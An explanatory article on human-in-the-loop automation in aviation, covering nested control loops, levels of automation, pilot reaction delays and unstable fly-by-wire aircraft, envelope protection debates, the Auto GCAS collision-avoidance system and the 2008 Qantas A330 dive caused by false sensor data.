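# Human-in-the-loop automation: why people stay in engineered control loops and when they are removed

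## Control loops and the places a person can hold in them

Human-in-the-loop automation is the practice of keeping a person in charge of a machine that could do most of its work alone. That person, the operator, may steer the machine, watch it, approve what it proposes or only be able to stop it. Airliners, nuclear power stations and air-defence batteries still have operators, but most lifts lost theirs decades ago, and some metro lines run trains with no staff aboard. Technical sophistication does not explain the difference, because the push-button lifts that replaced attendants ran on electrical relays, while an airliner with more than a hundred computers still has two pilots.

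### Loops inside loops

A control loop repeatedly measures the state of a system, compares it with a goal and acts to close the gap. A household thermostat is a common example. If it is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 18, it switches the boiler on, keeps measuring, and switches the boiler off a little above 20. When the room cools to a little below 20, the cycle starts again. No person takes part in this cycle, but a person chose the setting and may turn it up to 22 if they feel cold. These adjustments form a second, slower control loop around the first, with the person's skin as the sensor and comfort as the goal.

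An airliner has more layers, and they differ enormously in speed.

| Loop | Typical cycle | What it controls | Who or what usually runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilisation | Fractions of a second | Small swings of the nose and wings | Computers |
| Autopilot | Seconds | Heading, height, speed | The autopilot, with pilots watching |
| Route | Minutes | Waypoints, descent, detours | Pilots and a flight management computer, under instructions from air traffic control |
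| Dispatch | Hours | Departure time, fuel, planned route | The airline's dispatcher with planning software, and the captain |

Each loop supplies the goal for the one inside it. The dispatcher's plan fixes the route, the route determines the heading, the autopilot converts the heading into a bank angle, and the innermost loop moves the control surfaces until the wings hold that angle. Engineers use "inner loop" for the fast loop that keeps the machine steady and "outer loops" for the slower ones that set its course and purpose.

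This is why the phrase "a human in the loop" is ambiguous unless one says which loop. Jets with swept wings tend to weave from side to side, and a device called a yaw damper cancels the motion with small movements of the rudder. Pilots can switch it off, but in practice it works unattended. A captain in cruise therefore has no part in the yaw damper's loop, but supervises the autopilot's loop and takes a direct part in the route loop. The aircraft will not fly around a thunderstorm until a pilot commands it to.

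### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when the machine does not act until that person has acted or approved. Barshi's *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (2024) gives the example of driving a car with a manual gearbox through rush-hour traffic. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. A person is out of the loop when the machine acts and nobody can intervene in time. Barshi's example is a coffee maker that is filled in the evening and brews while the household sleeps.

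The coffee maker also shows why being on the loop is odd. Barshi imagines someone having to supervise it overnight. The machine would need to display its current state, the supervisor would need training in the order of the states, and an alarm clock would have to ring before each change. Designers of flight management systems tried to give pilots roughly this arrangement.

Psychologists use "out of the loop" in a second sense, for an operator who is still at the controls but has lost track of what the machine is doing. This is a known hazard of jobs that consist of watching. Airline dispatchers, for example, increasingly work with machine-learning programs that weigh wind, weight, traffic, crew hours and connecting passengers and then produce a flight plan. A dispatcher who can reject the plan is formally in the loop, but Barshi counts dispatchers as out of it in this second sense because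 they mostly can't see the reasoning behind the plan.

A further distinction concerns what happens when the operator does nothing. A navigation app that has found a faster road can ask the driver about it and keep to the old route until the driver taps yes. This is consent: nothing happens without a yes. Or the app can announce the new route and switch to it after a few seconds unless the driver declines. This is veto: it happens unless someone says no. With an operator who is asleep, busy or cut off, a consent system stands still and a veto system carries on. Consent is the safer arrangement where waiting is harmless, veto where delay is itself the danger. (The US military's definitions of autonomy in weapons turn on a similar line.)

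### Time budgets, safe states and operating domains

A veto is worth only as much as the time available for using it. The time budget is the time between the first sign of trouble and the last moment at which action still helps. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, lists what an air traffic controller would have to fit into it after an automatic warning of a collision: drop some unrelated task, observe and understand the situation, make a decision, and get a message to the aircraft. The operator can rescue the situation only if

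time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time budget

where the last term on the left includes the delay before the machine responds.

None of these terms can shrink to zero. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) cites flight experiments in which pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented suddenly saw either their instruments or the ground and had to level the aircraft. They took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls when they had only the instruments, and 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground. An airliner at cruising speed covers more than 300 metres in that time. These pilots knew they were being tested and what they had to do. An operator surprised by a fault must first work out what has gone wrong, which Sheridan warns can take much longer than designers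 expect.

Some machines do not need a person ready to take over quickly because they have a safe state, a condition they can reach by themselves and in which they do no harm. A train with a fault can brake to a stop. An airliner at 11,000 metres has no comparable state because it must keep flying until it lands. Even a train's safe state depends on circumstances, since stopping inside a burning tunnel is dangerous.

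An automated system also has an operating domain, which is the set of places, weather conditions and situations it is designed and approved for. An automatic landing system, for example, works on runways with suitable radio beams and in crosswinds up to a set limit. A system should run at the edge of its operating domain only if it can reach a safe state or an operator has enough time to take over.

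### Dividing the work between people and machines

Designers have long wanted a rule for deciding which tasks to automate. In their 1951 report, Fitts and nine other psychologists planned research for American air traffic control and sketched four possible futures. People might have no part in running the system, monitor automatic equipment, perform a few critical functions in a semi-automatic system, or keep primary control with the help of better displays and computers. To choose among them, the group compared people's abilities with those of the machines of the day.

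| Where people were better in 1951 | Where machines were better in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns | Repetitive routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then wiping it completely |
| Remembering a great deal for years and recalling what matters | Deduction and calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
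| Judgement | |

The comparison became known as Fitts's list and later, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts, as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Fitts and colleagues saw its weakness themselves, noting that nobody could foresee what machines might one day do. By 2014 Sheridan considered the list "well out of date", because sensors and computers had overtaken people on many of the points where it had rated people better. A division of labour based on what machines cannot yet do has to be redrawn whenever they improve. The 1951 report also concluded that human beings are poor monitors, so as a rule machines should monitor people and not the reverse. People tend to forget this conclusion, which did not depend on the state of technology in the same way.

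In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) treated automation as a matter of degree. They studied how an operator's control of a remote vehicle that searches the seabed and handles objects there varied with the amount of automation. The ten-step scale that comes from this work is now used far beyond undersea vehicles. The table's right-hand column adds the operator's place in the loop.

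| Level | What the computer does | Operator's place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does the whole job | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop (consent) |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a set time | On the loop (veto) |
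| 7 | Acts, then always reports | On the loop if there is still time to step in, otherwise out |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | As level 7, but only for a person who asks |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own program calls for it | Mostly out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

Sheridan's own 2014 version of the scale has nine levels; it leaves out the one at which the computer determines whether to report. He also uses the scale to argue that the old dispute over whether pilots and controllers should stay in the loop should be treated as a choice of level rather than a yes-or-no question.

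A single level can't fully describe a machine that does one part of a job entirely and another part not at all. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The navigation app scores very high on the first two, since it collects positions and traffic reports and calculates journey times without consulting anyone. On deciding, it is at level 4 when it recommends a route and level 6 when it switches routes after a countdown. On acting, it is at level 1, because the driver turns the wheel. Dividing the same journey by ability, as in Fitts's list, would assign calculation to the phone and leave the driver to recognise that a recommended short cut is flooded.

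### What the scales leave out

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that automation changes the work that remains and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. They reject the assumption, which all these schemes encourage, that a designer can give some tasks to a machine and leave the others as they were. In their view, a list of who does what misses the effects that matter, so they ask instead how people and automation can work well together. For example, a driver who starts using a navigation app has to judge when to distrust its instructions, and after a few years of following them may know the city too poorly to do so.

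The same thing can happen to professionals. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket. Its satellite receiver had lost its signal and begun estimating the ship's position, and the autopilot steered by those estimates for more than a day. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker reconstruct the grounding from the crew's point of view and conclude that automation creates new ways for errors to occur and delays their consequences. On a scale of automation levels, the ship's system would look like help with navigation, and its score would not show that an error could grow unnoticed for a day.

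Parasuraman and his co-authors accept that automation changes human activity, and they give this as the reason designers need a method for choosing what to automate. Researchers still disagree about whether levels and stages of automation can predict how people will perform. The critics have the stronger case so far. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the researcher Kaber, agree with him that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match what observers see there. The scales remain a convenient vocabulary for describing who does what at a given moment.

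They also don't specify when an operator should move from one level to another. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), examined this question using a plan for air traffic control in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. Frederick Taylor had recommended the same principle to factory managers in 1911. Dekker and Woods briefed working controllers, pilots and dispatchers on the rules of the future system and had them resolve invented incidents together, including a communications failure and a loss of cabin pressure. The controllers faced a double bind. Intervening early was hard to justify, because there was little evidence of trouble yet and stepping in reduced airspace capacity and took effort, but waiting meant taking over a situation that was already getting worse. Software that flags exceptions does not remove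 the dilemma, because somebody has to set its alarm threshold, and the alarm typically comes too early or too late.

That air traffic system existed only on paper, but Dekker and Woods point to a 1976 steelworks study with a similar result in a running plant. Supervisors of newly automated processes could see little of what the automation was doing. They did not know how their own actions would interact with its corrections, and they often let faults grow.

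A level of automation, then, is a poor description of an operator's job. A list of functions does better, because one person in one seat can keep some of them and lose others. At the start of powered flight nobody needed such a list: the Wright brothers, as David (2023), in *Controlling Aircraft*, observes, personally did the research, building, testing, flying, maintenance and even the air traffic control, and these jobs have been splitting up and moving away from the aircraft ever since. The operator's own share, in aircraft and elsewhere, comes down to six functions:

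- stabilising the machine from moment to moment;
- keeping it within limits of speed, angle and load;
- monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails;
- handling situations that its designers did not foresee;
- approving or stopping the use of force;
- answering for the result.

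## Stabilising an aircraft: a task that became too fast for pilots

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told a society of engineers that wings and engines were ready, but that the "inability to balance and steer" still prevented flight. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) quotes the speech while tracing how engineers came to study the pilot as a component of a control loop. The Wrights solved the problem by having the pilot do the balancing. Their Flyer was unstable in pitch, so its nose would not stay level without the pilot's corrections, according to AGARD's *Handling Qualities of Unstable Highly Augmented Aircraft*, a 1991 NATO report. Later designers built stable aircraft, which pilots could fly safely for hours. In the 1970s some designers returned to unstable aircraft but used computers to balance them.

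### What delay does to a controller

Every controller acts on slightly old information. If an aircraft's nose rises and falls in a regular cycle, a correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes the same way as the motion and makes it bigger. The aircraft's own response usually takes up part of that half cycle. In many aircraft, for instance, the stick sets how fast the wings roll, so the bank angle builds up gradually and lags the stick by a quarter of a cycle. The pilot then has only the remaining quarter to see the error and move the stick.

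McRuer and Krendel describe experiments in which an instructor pilot used a stiff stick to try to keep an error shown on a screen at zero, while a computer simulated vehicles with different dynamics. When the stick set the vehicle's speed of rotation, the pilot's movements looked like a scaled copy of the error, 0.14 seconds late. When it set the acceleration instead, as in a spacecraft without dampers, the pilot had to respond to how fast the error was changing, and the delay grew to 0.43 seconds.

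The pilot thus behaved differently with each vehicle, but the combination of pilot and vehicle hardly changed. McRuer and Krendel call this regularity the crossover model:

pilot × aircraft ≈ w·exp(−Ts)/s

Here dividing by s stands for accumulation over time, and exp(−Ts) for a delay of T seconds. The crossover frequency w, in radians per second, marks the boundary of useful control: the loop suppresses errors that vary more slowly than w and does little about faster ones. The phase margin measures how much further the correction could slip, in degrees of a cycle, before the loop began to oscillate by itself:

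phase margin = 90 − 57.3·w·T degrees

Suppose a pilot has a delay of 0.3 seconds and a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, or one cycle about every two seconds. The phase margin would be 90 degrees without the delay, but the delay reduces it by 51.6 degrees, to about 38. At a crossover frequency of 5.2 radians per second, the margin would be zero.

If the pilot flies the aircraft from the ground over a satellite link that adds one second of delay, T becomes 1.3 seconds, and the same 38-degree margin allows a crossover frequency of only 0.7 radians per second, a cycle of about nine seconds. In the model, the typical error for slow disturbances is inversely proportional to the crossover frequency, so this pilot's errors would be about four times as large as without the link. Queijo and Riley (1975), in *Fixed-Base Simulator Study of the Effect of Time Delays in Visual Cues*, found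 that even an extra 0.047 seconds of delay in the simulator's picture could harm tracking, and that pilots tolerated at most about 0.141 seconds.

### Balancing an aircraft that falls over

An unstable aircraft is harder to control because its errors grow while the pilot is still reacting. The simplest model is K/(s−a). A deviation left alone grows as exp(a·t), so it doubles every 0.693/a seconds. Suppose the controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, but T seconds late. It must push hard enough to outrun the growth, which sets a minimum strength for the response, and the phase margin (now in radians) becomes

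phase margin = arctan(w/a) − w·T

Because arctan(x) is smaller than x for positive x, the margin is always smaller than w·(1/a − T). If a·T is 1 or more, the margin is therefore negative at every frequency, and proportional control cannot stabilise the aircraft, however strong the response.

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the growth rate a must stay below 3.3 per second, so nobody can control a deviation that doubles in less than about 0.21 seconds. Over the satellite link, the shortest controllable doubling time rises to 0.9 seconds.

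These limits assume a perfect controller with no margin. The pilot with a 0.3-second delay needs a doubling time of nearly one second to keep the 38-degree margin of the earlier example, even with the best choice of response. A proposed US military specification from around 1980 was stricter, requiring a doubling time of at least six seconds even for a degraded aircraft that the pilot could control safely only with an excessive workload. Pilots also have to navigate, talk on the radio and deal with whatever caused the degradation, and an aircraft that needs constant balancing leaves them little attention for these tasks.

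But 0.3 seconds is a round figure, and people can do better for short periods. When McRuer and Krendel's instructor pilot controlled a simulated vehicle whose errors doubled every 0.35 seconds, the estimated delay fell to 0.07 seconds. Jex, McDonnell and Phatak turned this ability into a test in *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research* (1966). They made a simulated system steadily more unstable until the operator lost control, and found that the point at which this happened depended mainly on the operator's delay. Other laboratories later used such tasks to measure the effects of alcohol, fatigue and heat.

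### Why designers gave up stability

An aircraft is stable in pitch when its centre of gravity lies ahead of the point where the lift acts. The tail must then push down to keep the nose up, and the wings must carry this extra load as well as the tail's weight. Stein (2003), a control engineer at Honeywell, explains that a less stable aircraft puts less of this load on its wings and can also manoeuvre faster. The F-16 fighter used this "relaxed stability". Norris writes in *Key F-16 Design Advances Highlight Multirole Functionality, New Tech* that its designers placed the centre of gravity behind the centre of lift and gained agility, range and a smaller tail.

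They could do so because of fly-by-wire, in which the pilot's inputs go to computers that move the control surfaces. NASA flew its first digital version on 25 May 1972 in a converted F-8 fighter. According to *Computers Take Flight* (Tomayko, 2000), the main computer was of the type that had guided Apollo's lunar lander, with three channels of analogue electronics as a backup. No cables or rods connected the stick to the control surfaces. The test pilot, Gary Krier, had spent more than 200 hours in a ground simulator made from a modified F-8 airframe, and he took off towards a dry lake bed where he could land straight ahead in an emergency. Because the F-8 was a conventional airframe, the flights tested the computers without the added risk of an unstable design.

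The F-16 prototype, which flew in 1974, took that further step with analogue computers. Within ten years of Krier's flight, according to Tomayko, digital control was the only kind that designers of new military aircraft used. Some of these aircraft fell well outside what a pilot could balance. AGARD gives these doubling times in pitch:

| Aircraft | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| X-29, US research aircraft with forward-swept wings | 0.15 s at worst |
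| EAP, British experimental fighter | 0.18 s at worst |
| Jaguar, converted to fly-by-wire and made unstable for tests | 0.25 s at worst |
| Rafale, French fighter demonstrator | About 0.4 s |

The F-16 is less unstable than the X-29, which Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, calls the most unstable fighter-like aircraft ever tested. The X-29's instability varied greatly with flight conditions. The growth rates in Grauer's models imply that a disturbance would double in 0.46 seconds on a landing approach and in less than 0.14 seconds at low altitude and nine-tenths of the speed of sound.

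Stein compares flying the X-29 by hand to balancing a one-foot stick and thinks nobody could be expected to do it for long. The delay model supports this. Even an exceptional pilot with a delay of 0.15 seconds, half the usual figure, would have a margin of at most 7 degrees when errors doubled every 0.15 seconds. With the computers running, test pilots found the aircraft pleasant and easy to fly and did not notice the instability. The computers made the aircraft respond smoothly to the control stick, and people control that kind of vehicle best.

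### Computers have limits too

A computer reacts faster than a pilot, but the same kind of limit applies to it. Engineers measure a control loop by its sensitivity, the size of an error with control divided by its size without. The loop reduces errors when the sensitivity is below 1 and amplifies them when it is above 1. A theorem by Hendrik Bode implies that the logarithm of the sensitivity, added up over all frequencies, totals zero for a stable aircraft and a larger amount, π·a, for one with a single unstable motion. Stein calls this total "dirt" because a designer can shovel it from one frequency to another but can't get rid of it.

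The increase in sensitivity must also fit within a limited range of frequencies, since no hardware responds predictably at very high ones. For the X-29, Stein took a growth rate of 6 per second, assumed hardware that was reliable up to 40 radians per second, and required good control up to 3 radians per second. The sensitivity then had to reach about 1.75 at some frequency, whatever the control program. If the hardware's limit of 40 is replaced with a pilot's 10 to 15 radians per second, Stein's formula for the balanced stick gives a sensitivity between 3.5 and 6.6.

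Several design teams argued for a long time over why their X-29 controllers missed the usual 45-degree margin before accepting that no controller could reach it. The aircraft flew with an exemption and completed 374 flights safely, with engineers monitoring its stability from the ground. Grauer has since confirmed Stein's general argument and numbers, but disputes how Stein arrived at the limit of 40 radians per second. Stein attributed the limit mainly to airframe bending, but the first bending motions began at about 70 radians per second. NASA's new X-59 supersonic aircraft has had the same difficulty as the X-29.

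### Replacing the manual backup

When the automatic stabiliser of a stable aircraft fails, the pilot can keep flying, though less comfortably. If it fails on an unstable aircraft like the X-29, Stein writes, the pilot ejects or dies. The electronics as a whole therefore had to be more reliable than any of their parts. Under certification guidance for airliners, any failure condition that would destroy the aircraft should have a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour. Stein estimates that even the best individual electronic equipment fails once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours.

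Designers close the gap by installing several copies of the channel and letting them vote. With three channels, two healthy ones can outvote a faulty one. Suppose each channel fails independently once in 10,000 hours and all work at take-off. The chance of losing two out of three in the first hour is about 3 × (1/10,000)², or 3 in 100 million, which is thirty times too high. With five channels, three must fail before the majority is lost, and the chance of that in the first hour is about 10 × (1/10,000)³, or 1 in 100 billion.

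Voting is difficult because healthy channels never agree exactly. Their sensors pick up different noise and their clocks run at slightly different rates. If each program adds up its inputs over time, these small differences accumulate and eventually exceed any threshold. One remedy is to give all channels the same data and clock, so their outputs should match bit for bit, but this requires very reliable connections between them.

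The assumption that the copies fail independently is weaker, because a programming mistake present in every copy makes all of them fail together, and voting cannot detect it. The F-8 team tested backup software for such faults, which NASA credits as a model for many later aircraft. The X-29 carried three digital channels and three simpler analogue ones. The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988 as the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire. Stein describes two of its channels as built on one make of processor and two on another, with software written by separate teams in different programming languages.

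Nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The figure therefore comes from analysis, which can miss faults. AGARD reports that engineers were still finding potentially disastrous single faults in the X-29's control system after more than 100 flights. The A320's safety also rested on a stable airframe and a mechanical trim system, which pilots could use to land if the computers failed in cruise, though probably not if they failed just before touchdown. In 2003 Stein described the safety records of the A320 and the fly-by-wire Boeing 777 as strong.

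The delay between a machine's first being able to do this job and its taking the job over was therefore short in fighters and longer in airliners. Digital computers flew an aircraft without a mechanical link in 1972. Fighter pilots lost the stabilising loop with the F-16 prototype two years later, and airline pilots with the A320 sixteen years later. In both cases they kept the outer loops, and their sticks became a way of asking for a motion. (The same computers can also refuse a dangerous request, which is called envelope protection.)

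### When the pilot makes the loop unstable

The loop that the pilot still controls can become unstable. In a pilot-induced oscillation, each correction arrives so late that it enlarges the next swing, and the pilot responds to the larger error by correcting harder. Fly-by-wire can make this more likely because filters, computers and the stick mechanism add delays. In its original form, the X-29 took 0.18 seconds to respond in pitch to a push on the stick. Adding this to a pilot's delay of 0.3 seconds lowers the frequency at which the stability margin vanishes from 5.2 to 3.3 radians per second. The F-8 also suffered a pilot-induced oscillation, and NASA's *F-8 Digital Fly-By-Wire (DFBW)* archive lists film of it from 18 April 1978.

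Longer delays did not always lead to worse pilot ratings, however. The X-29's roll response was slower still, at 0.23 seconds, but pilots rated it good to excellent. AGARD notes that this contradicted both the military specifications and earlier evidence.

A more dangerous form of delay, called rate limiting, appears only in large manoeuvres. Hydraulic actuators can move a control surface only so fast. If the pilot and the stabilising program together demand faster movement, the surface falls behind, and its smooth motion becomes a triangular wave that lags further and further. The change can be abrupt. In Stein's simulation of an X-29 controller, the aircraft follows small commands, wobbles on a larger one, and diverges completely when the command is only slightly larger still. A stable aircraft may recover once the demand subsides, but an unstable one may already have moved too far for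 its surfaces to bring it back.

The Swedish Gripen fighter was about half as unstable as the X-29. On 2 February 1989 a prototype crashed on landing, and the pilot escaped with minor injuries. Stein attributes the crash to unstable oscillations in which the actuators reached their limits. The control hardware had apparently worked as designed, so the engineers rewrote the control program. In August 1993 another Gripen crashed for similar reasons. After a second redesign the aircraft went into regular production. A prototype of the American F-22 went through similar oscillations in 1992. Redundant channels did not help in any of these cases, because they all ran the same flawed design.

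Letting go of the stick takes the pilot out of the oscillation. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick as normal procedure during catapult launches from American aircraft carriers. The computer sets the nose angle needed to climb away, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots should try to "remain out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely. In this report's terms, they are on the loop, although they have very little time to save the aircraft if something goes wrong.

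### Landing a drone from far away

The satellite delay calculated earlier causes remote pilots the most trouble during landing. For years, the US Air Force stationed a second crew near the runway to land its Predator and Reaper drones by hand over a direct radio link, while crews on another continent flew the rest of the mission by satellite. The US Army gave its Gray Eagle, a close relative of the Predator from the same manufacturer, an automatic landing system. The operator orders the landing and can call it off, but does not fly the aircraft. Automatic landing also removes the need for steering signals from the ground in the last seconds, when a jammed or broken link would be most dangerous.

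Overall accident rates are a poor way to judge automatic landing, even though the two services look like a natural experiment. The Gray Eagle is a later design with a different engine, and the services trained their operators differently and flew different missions. A total per flight hour also mixes landing accidents with engine failures and lost links, and it makes a drone that stays up all day look safer than one that lands every few hours. A fair comparison would count landing accidents per landing, on similar runways and in similar winds. Even without such a comparison, the delay calculation supports automatic landing, at least over a satellite link. The Air Force has since adopted automatic landing for the Reaper.

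## Software that limits or overrides the pilot

Envelope protection blocks commands that would stall the wing or overload the airframe. Other programs fly the aircraft themselves for a few seconds, or until it has landed. One of them has saved at least 13 fighter pilots from hitting the ground. Another, on the Boeing 737 MAX, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

### Hard limits and soft limits

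Airbus gives its fly-by-wire airliners hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed. If the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the computers raise the nose only until the wing nears its stalling angle or the load reaches 2.5 g, two and a half times the aircraft's weight. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777, which a pilot can exceed by pulling hard enough. Near a limit, the controls grow heavier and warnings sound. The 777 also has a switch that gives the pilot direct control. Evans points out in *Safety in Avionics* (1999) that Airbus has no single equivalent.

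The Airbus limits apply only in "normal law", the control program that runs while enough sensors and computers are working. After some failures, the computers switch to a simpler program with fewer protections, as they did on Air France 447 in 2009 before its crew stalled the aircraft.

Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who led aircraft evaluation at the US pilots' union, wanted Airbus to let pilots override the g limit. He proposed a button on the stick that would allow an extra half g at the first press and another half g at the second. An airliner's structure has a 50 per cent safety margin, so it should survive about 3.75 g, and Rogers argued that a pilot about to hit a mountain would accept some damage to avoid the crash.

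John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, replied that most fatal accidents involved either a loss of control or a sound aircraft flown into the ground, and that hard limits helped with both. Airline pilots rarely exceed 1.25 g in their careers. With hard limits, they can pull the stick fully back at once without worrying about a stall, while the aircraft retracts its speed brakes and adds thrust. Lauber also objected that nobody had data for designing training on the button, and that an extra half g might turn the beginning of a stall into a full one.

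The lift a wing can produce grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft flying at k times its stalling speed can pull at most k² g before it stalls. At 1.3 times the stalling speed, which is typical for an approach, the maximum is 1.7 g, and Rogers's button would do nothing. It would help only above about 1.6 times the stalling speed. Aircraft often hit terrain during an approach, so the button would have been useful less often than Rogers's argument implies.

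Evans argued for soft limits by citing a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it could correct no further, then disconnected. The aircraft rolled over and fell from about 12,200 metres to 2,700 metres in two minutes. The crew pulled 5 g to recover, which tore off large parts of the tail, and then landed in San Francisco. Lauber answered that an Airbus would have descended to keep its speed before the upset began. The 747 showed that an airframe can survive loads far beyond its official limit, but its crew needed to pull 5 g only because nothing had stopped the earlier loss of speed.

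The ditching of a US Airways A320 on the Hudson River in 2009 offers qualified support for hard limits. After birds had stopped both engines, the captain could pull the stick fully back just above the water without risk of stalling, and all 155 people aboard survived. But the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) that the software had weakened the captain's commands in the last 15 metres. According to the NTSB, Airbus's training did not mention that the software could do this, and the wing's angle to the airflow was still about 3.5 degrees below the maximum.

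Rogers's broader argument in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999) is harder to answer. He writes that a designer who rules out an override must have foreseen every contingency. In 1993, an A320 landed in Warsaw on a runway so wet that its wheels skimmed over the water. The software required weight on both main wheels before it would allow reverse thrust. By the time this condition was met, too little runway remained to stop, and two people died. Airbus later changed the logic but still gave pilots no override.

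Accident records do not show which philosophy is better. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) conclude in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that either works when the manufacturer applies it consistently in design, training and operations.

### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

Pilots of fast jets sometimes faint in tight turns or lose their sense of which way is up. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Air Force tried six warning systems on the F-16, but Amy Burns, who managed its research on collision avoidance, said the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and other pilots ignored the alarms or switched them off because they came too early.

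The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, flies the recovery itself:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital terrain map. Satellite and inertial navigation fix the aircraft's position on it during the flight.
2. The software keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, divides this path into a short delay, a roll and pull-up, and a straight climb. The prediction takes account of the aircraft's mass, external load and available thrust.
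3. The software scans the map ahead and keeps the highest point at each distance, which reduces the landscape to a single profile.
4. As the predicted path approaches the profile, two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move together. At the instant the path touches the profile, as Fabara explains in *Keeping the warfighter safe* (2012), the autopilot takes over.
5. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5 g until it is clear of the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

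The difficult decision is when to act. In test flights, pilots dived towards the ground at many angles and pulled out when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They generally kept about 1.5 seconds in hand. The engineers set Auto GCAS to act with only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left, when a pilot no longer has time to recover unaided. For a dive with the wings level, the height needed is roughly

height = v²(1 − cos γ)/((n − 1)g) + t·v·sin γ

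where v is the speed, γ the dive angle, n the pull in g and t the time left in hand. At 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, a 5-g pull uses about 140 metres. A pilot who wants 1.5 seconds in hand therefore starts to pull at about 290 metres. Software that waits until half a second remains starts at about 190. A conscious pilot who is flying normally has already pulled up by then and never meets the system.

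The test pilots came to trust the system because of this late activation. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 of them and found that the absence of false alarms mattered most. The pilots also valued the system's reliability, the converging arrowheads and a manoeuvre that matched their own training. These pilots were experts who had watched the system work repeatedly, so the interviews are weaker evidence about ordinary squadron pilots. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots who rely on the system too much might fly more aggressively.

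The designers ranked their goals in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. The software therefore does nothing if it can't establish with reasonable certainty that a manoeuvre will not make matters worse, and the pilot is then no worse off than in an F-16 without it. The pilot can also end a recovery at any time, switch the system off, or pull harder than it does. The first pilot it saved was conscious and pulled 7 g, which brought the aircraft out of its dive hundreds of metres higher than the automatic recovery would have.

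In the final test programme, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*. The crews gradually reduced the reaction time they left, from at least four seconds in early runs to a minimum of 1.5 seconds in later ones. Engineers estimate that the system could prevent 98 per cent of F-16 crashes of this kind.

Published counts of real saves vary by date. Shapiro reported the fourth save in May 2016, when a student fainted in a turn of more than 8 g and was less than four seconds from the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The latest figure, at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, comes from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, quoted in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения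 с землей* (2026) on 2 December. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, but its count is plausible because a pilot who has not recovered with less than a second left will almost certainly crash.

Squadrons began to receive the system in September 2014, although the technology had existed for about two decades. Shapiro dates a fully functional version to the early 1990s, and Skoog credits it with saving the test aircraft in 1995. The Air Force then halted the programme because of its accident data. A 2003 review found that those data did not include flying hours and so could not be used to calculate accident rates.

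Late activation is harder to arrange in other kinds of flying. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, tested a version for light aircraft. It prevented 98.5 per cent of crashes in more than 60,000 simulated situations. But when they ran it on recorded tracks from more than 8,000 real flights, it would have intervened needlessly on over 30 per cent of them. Most of these interventions would have been near airports, because the software often could not distinguish the deliberate descent of a landing from an accident.

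### Acting on false data

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began to send brief false readings. Some gave the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing, as about 50 degrees, far above the stalling angle. The flight control computers filtered such spikes by ignoring a sudden jump and using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as genuine.

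The stall protection pushed the nose down twice within three minutes, and the first dive threw people against the ceiling. The captain pulled back on the stick, at first without effect. The false command lasted less than two seconds, so the crew had almost no time to react. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Airbus rewrote the filter. Investigators found no other case of its flaw causing a dive in 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft.

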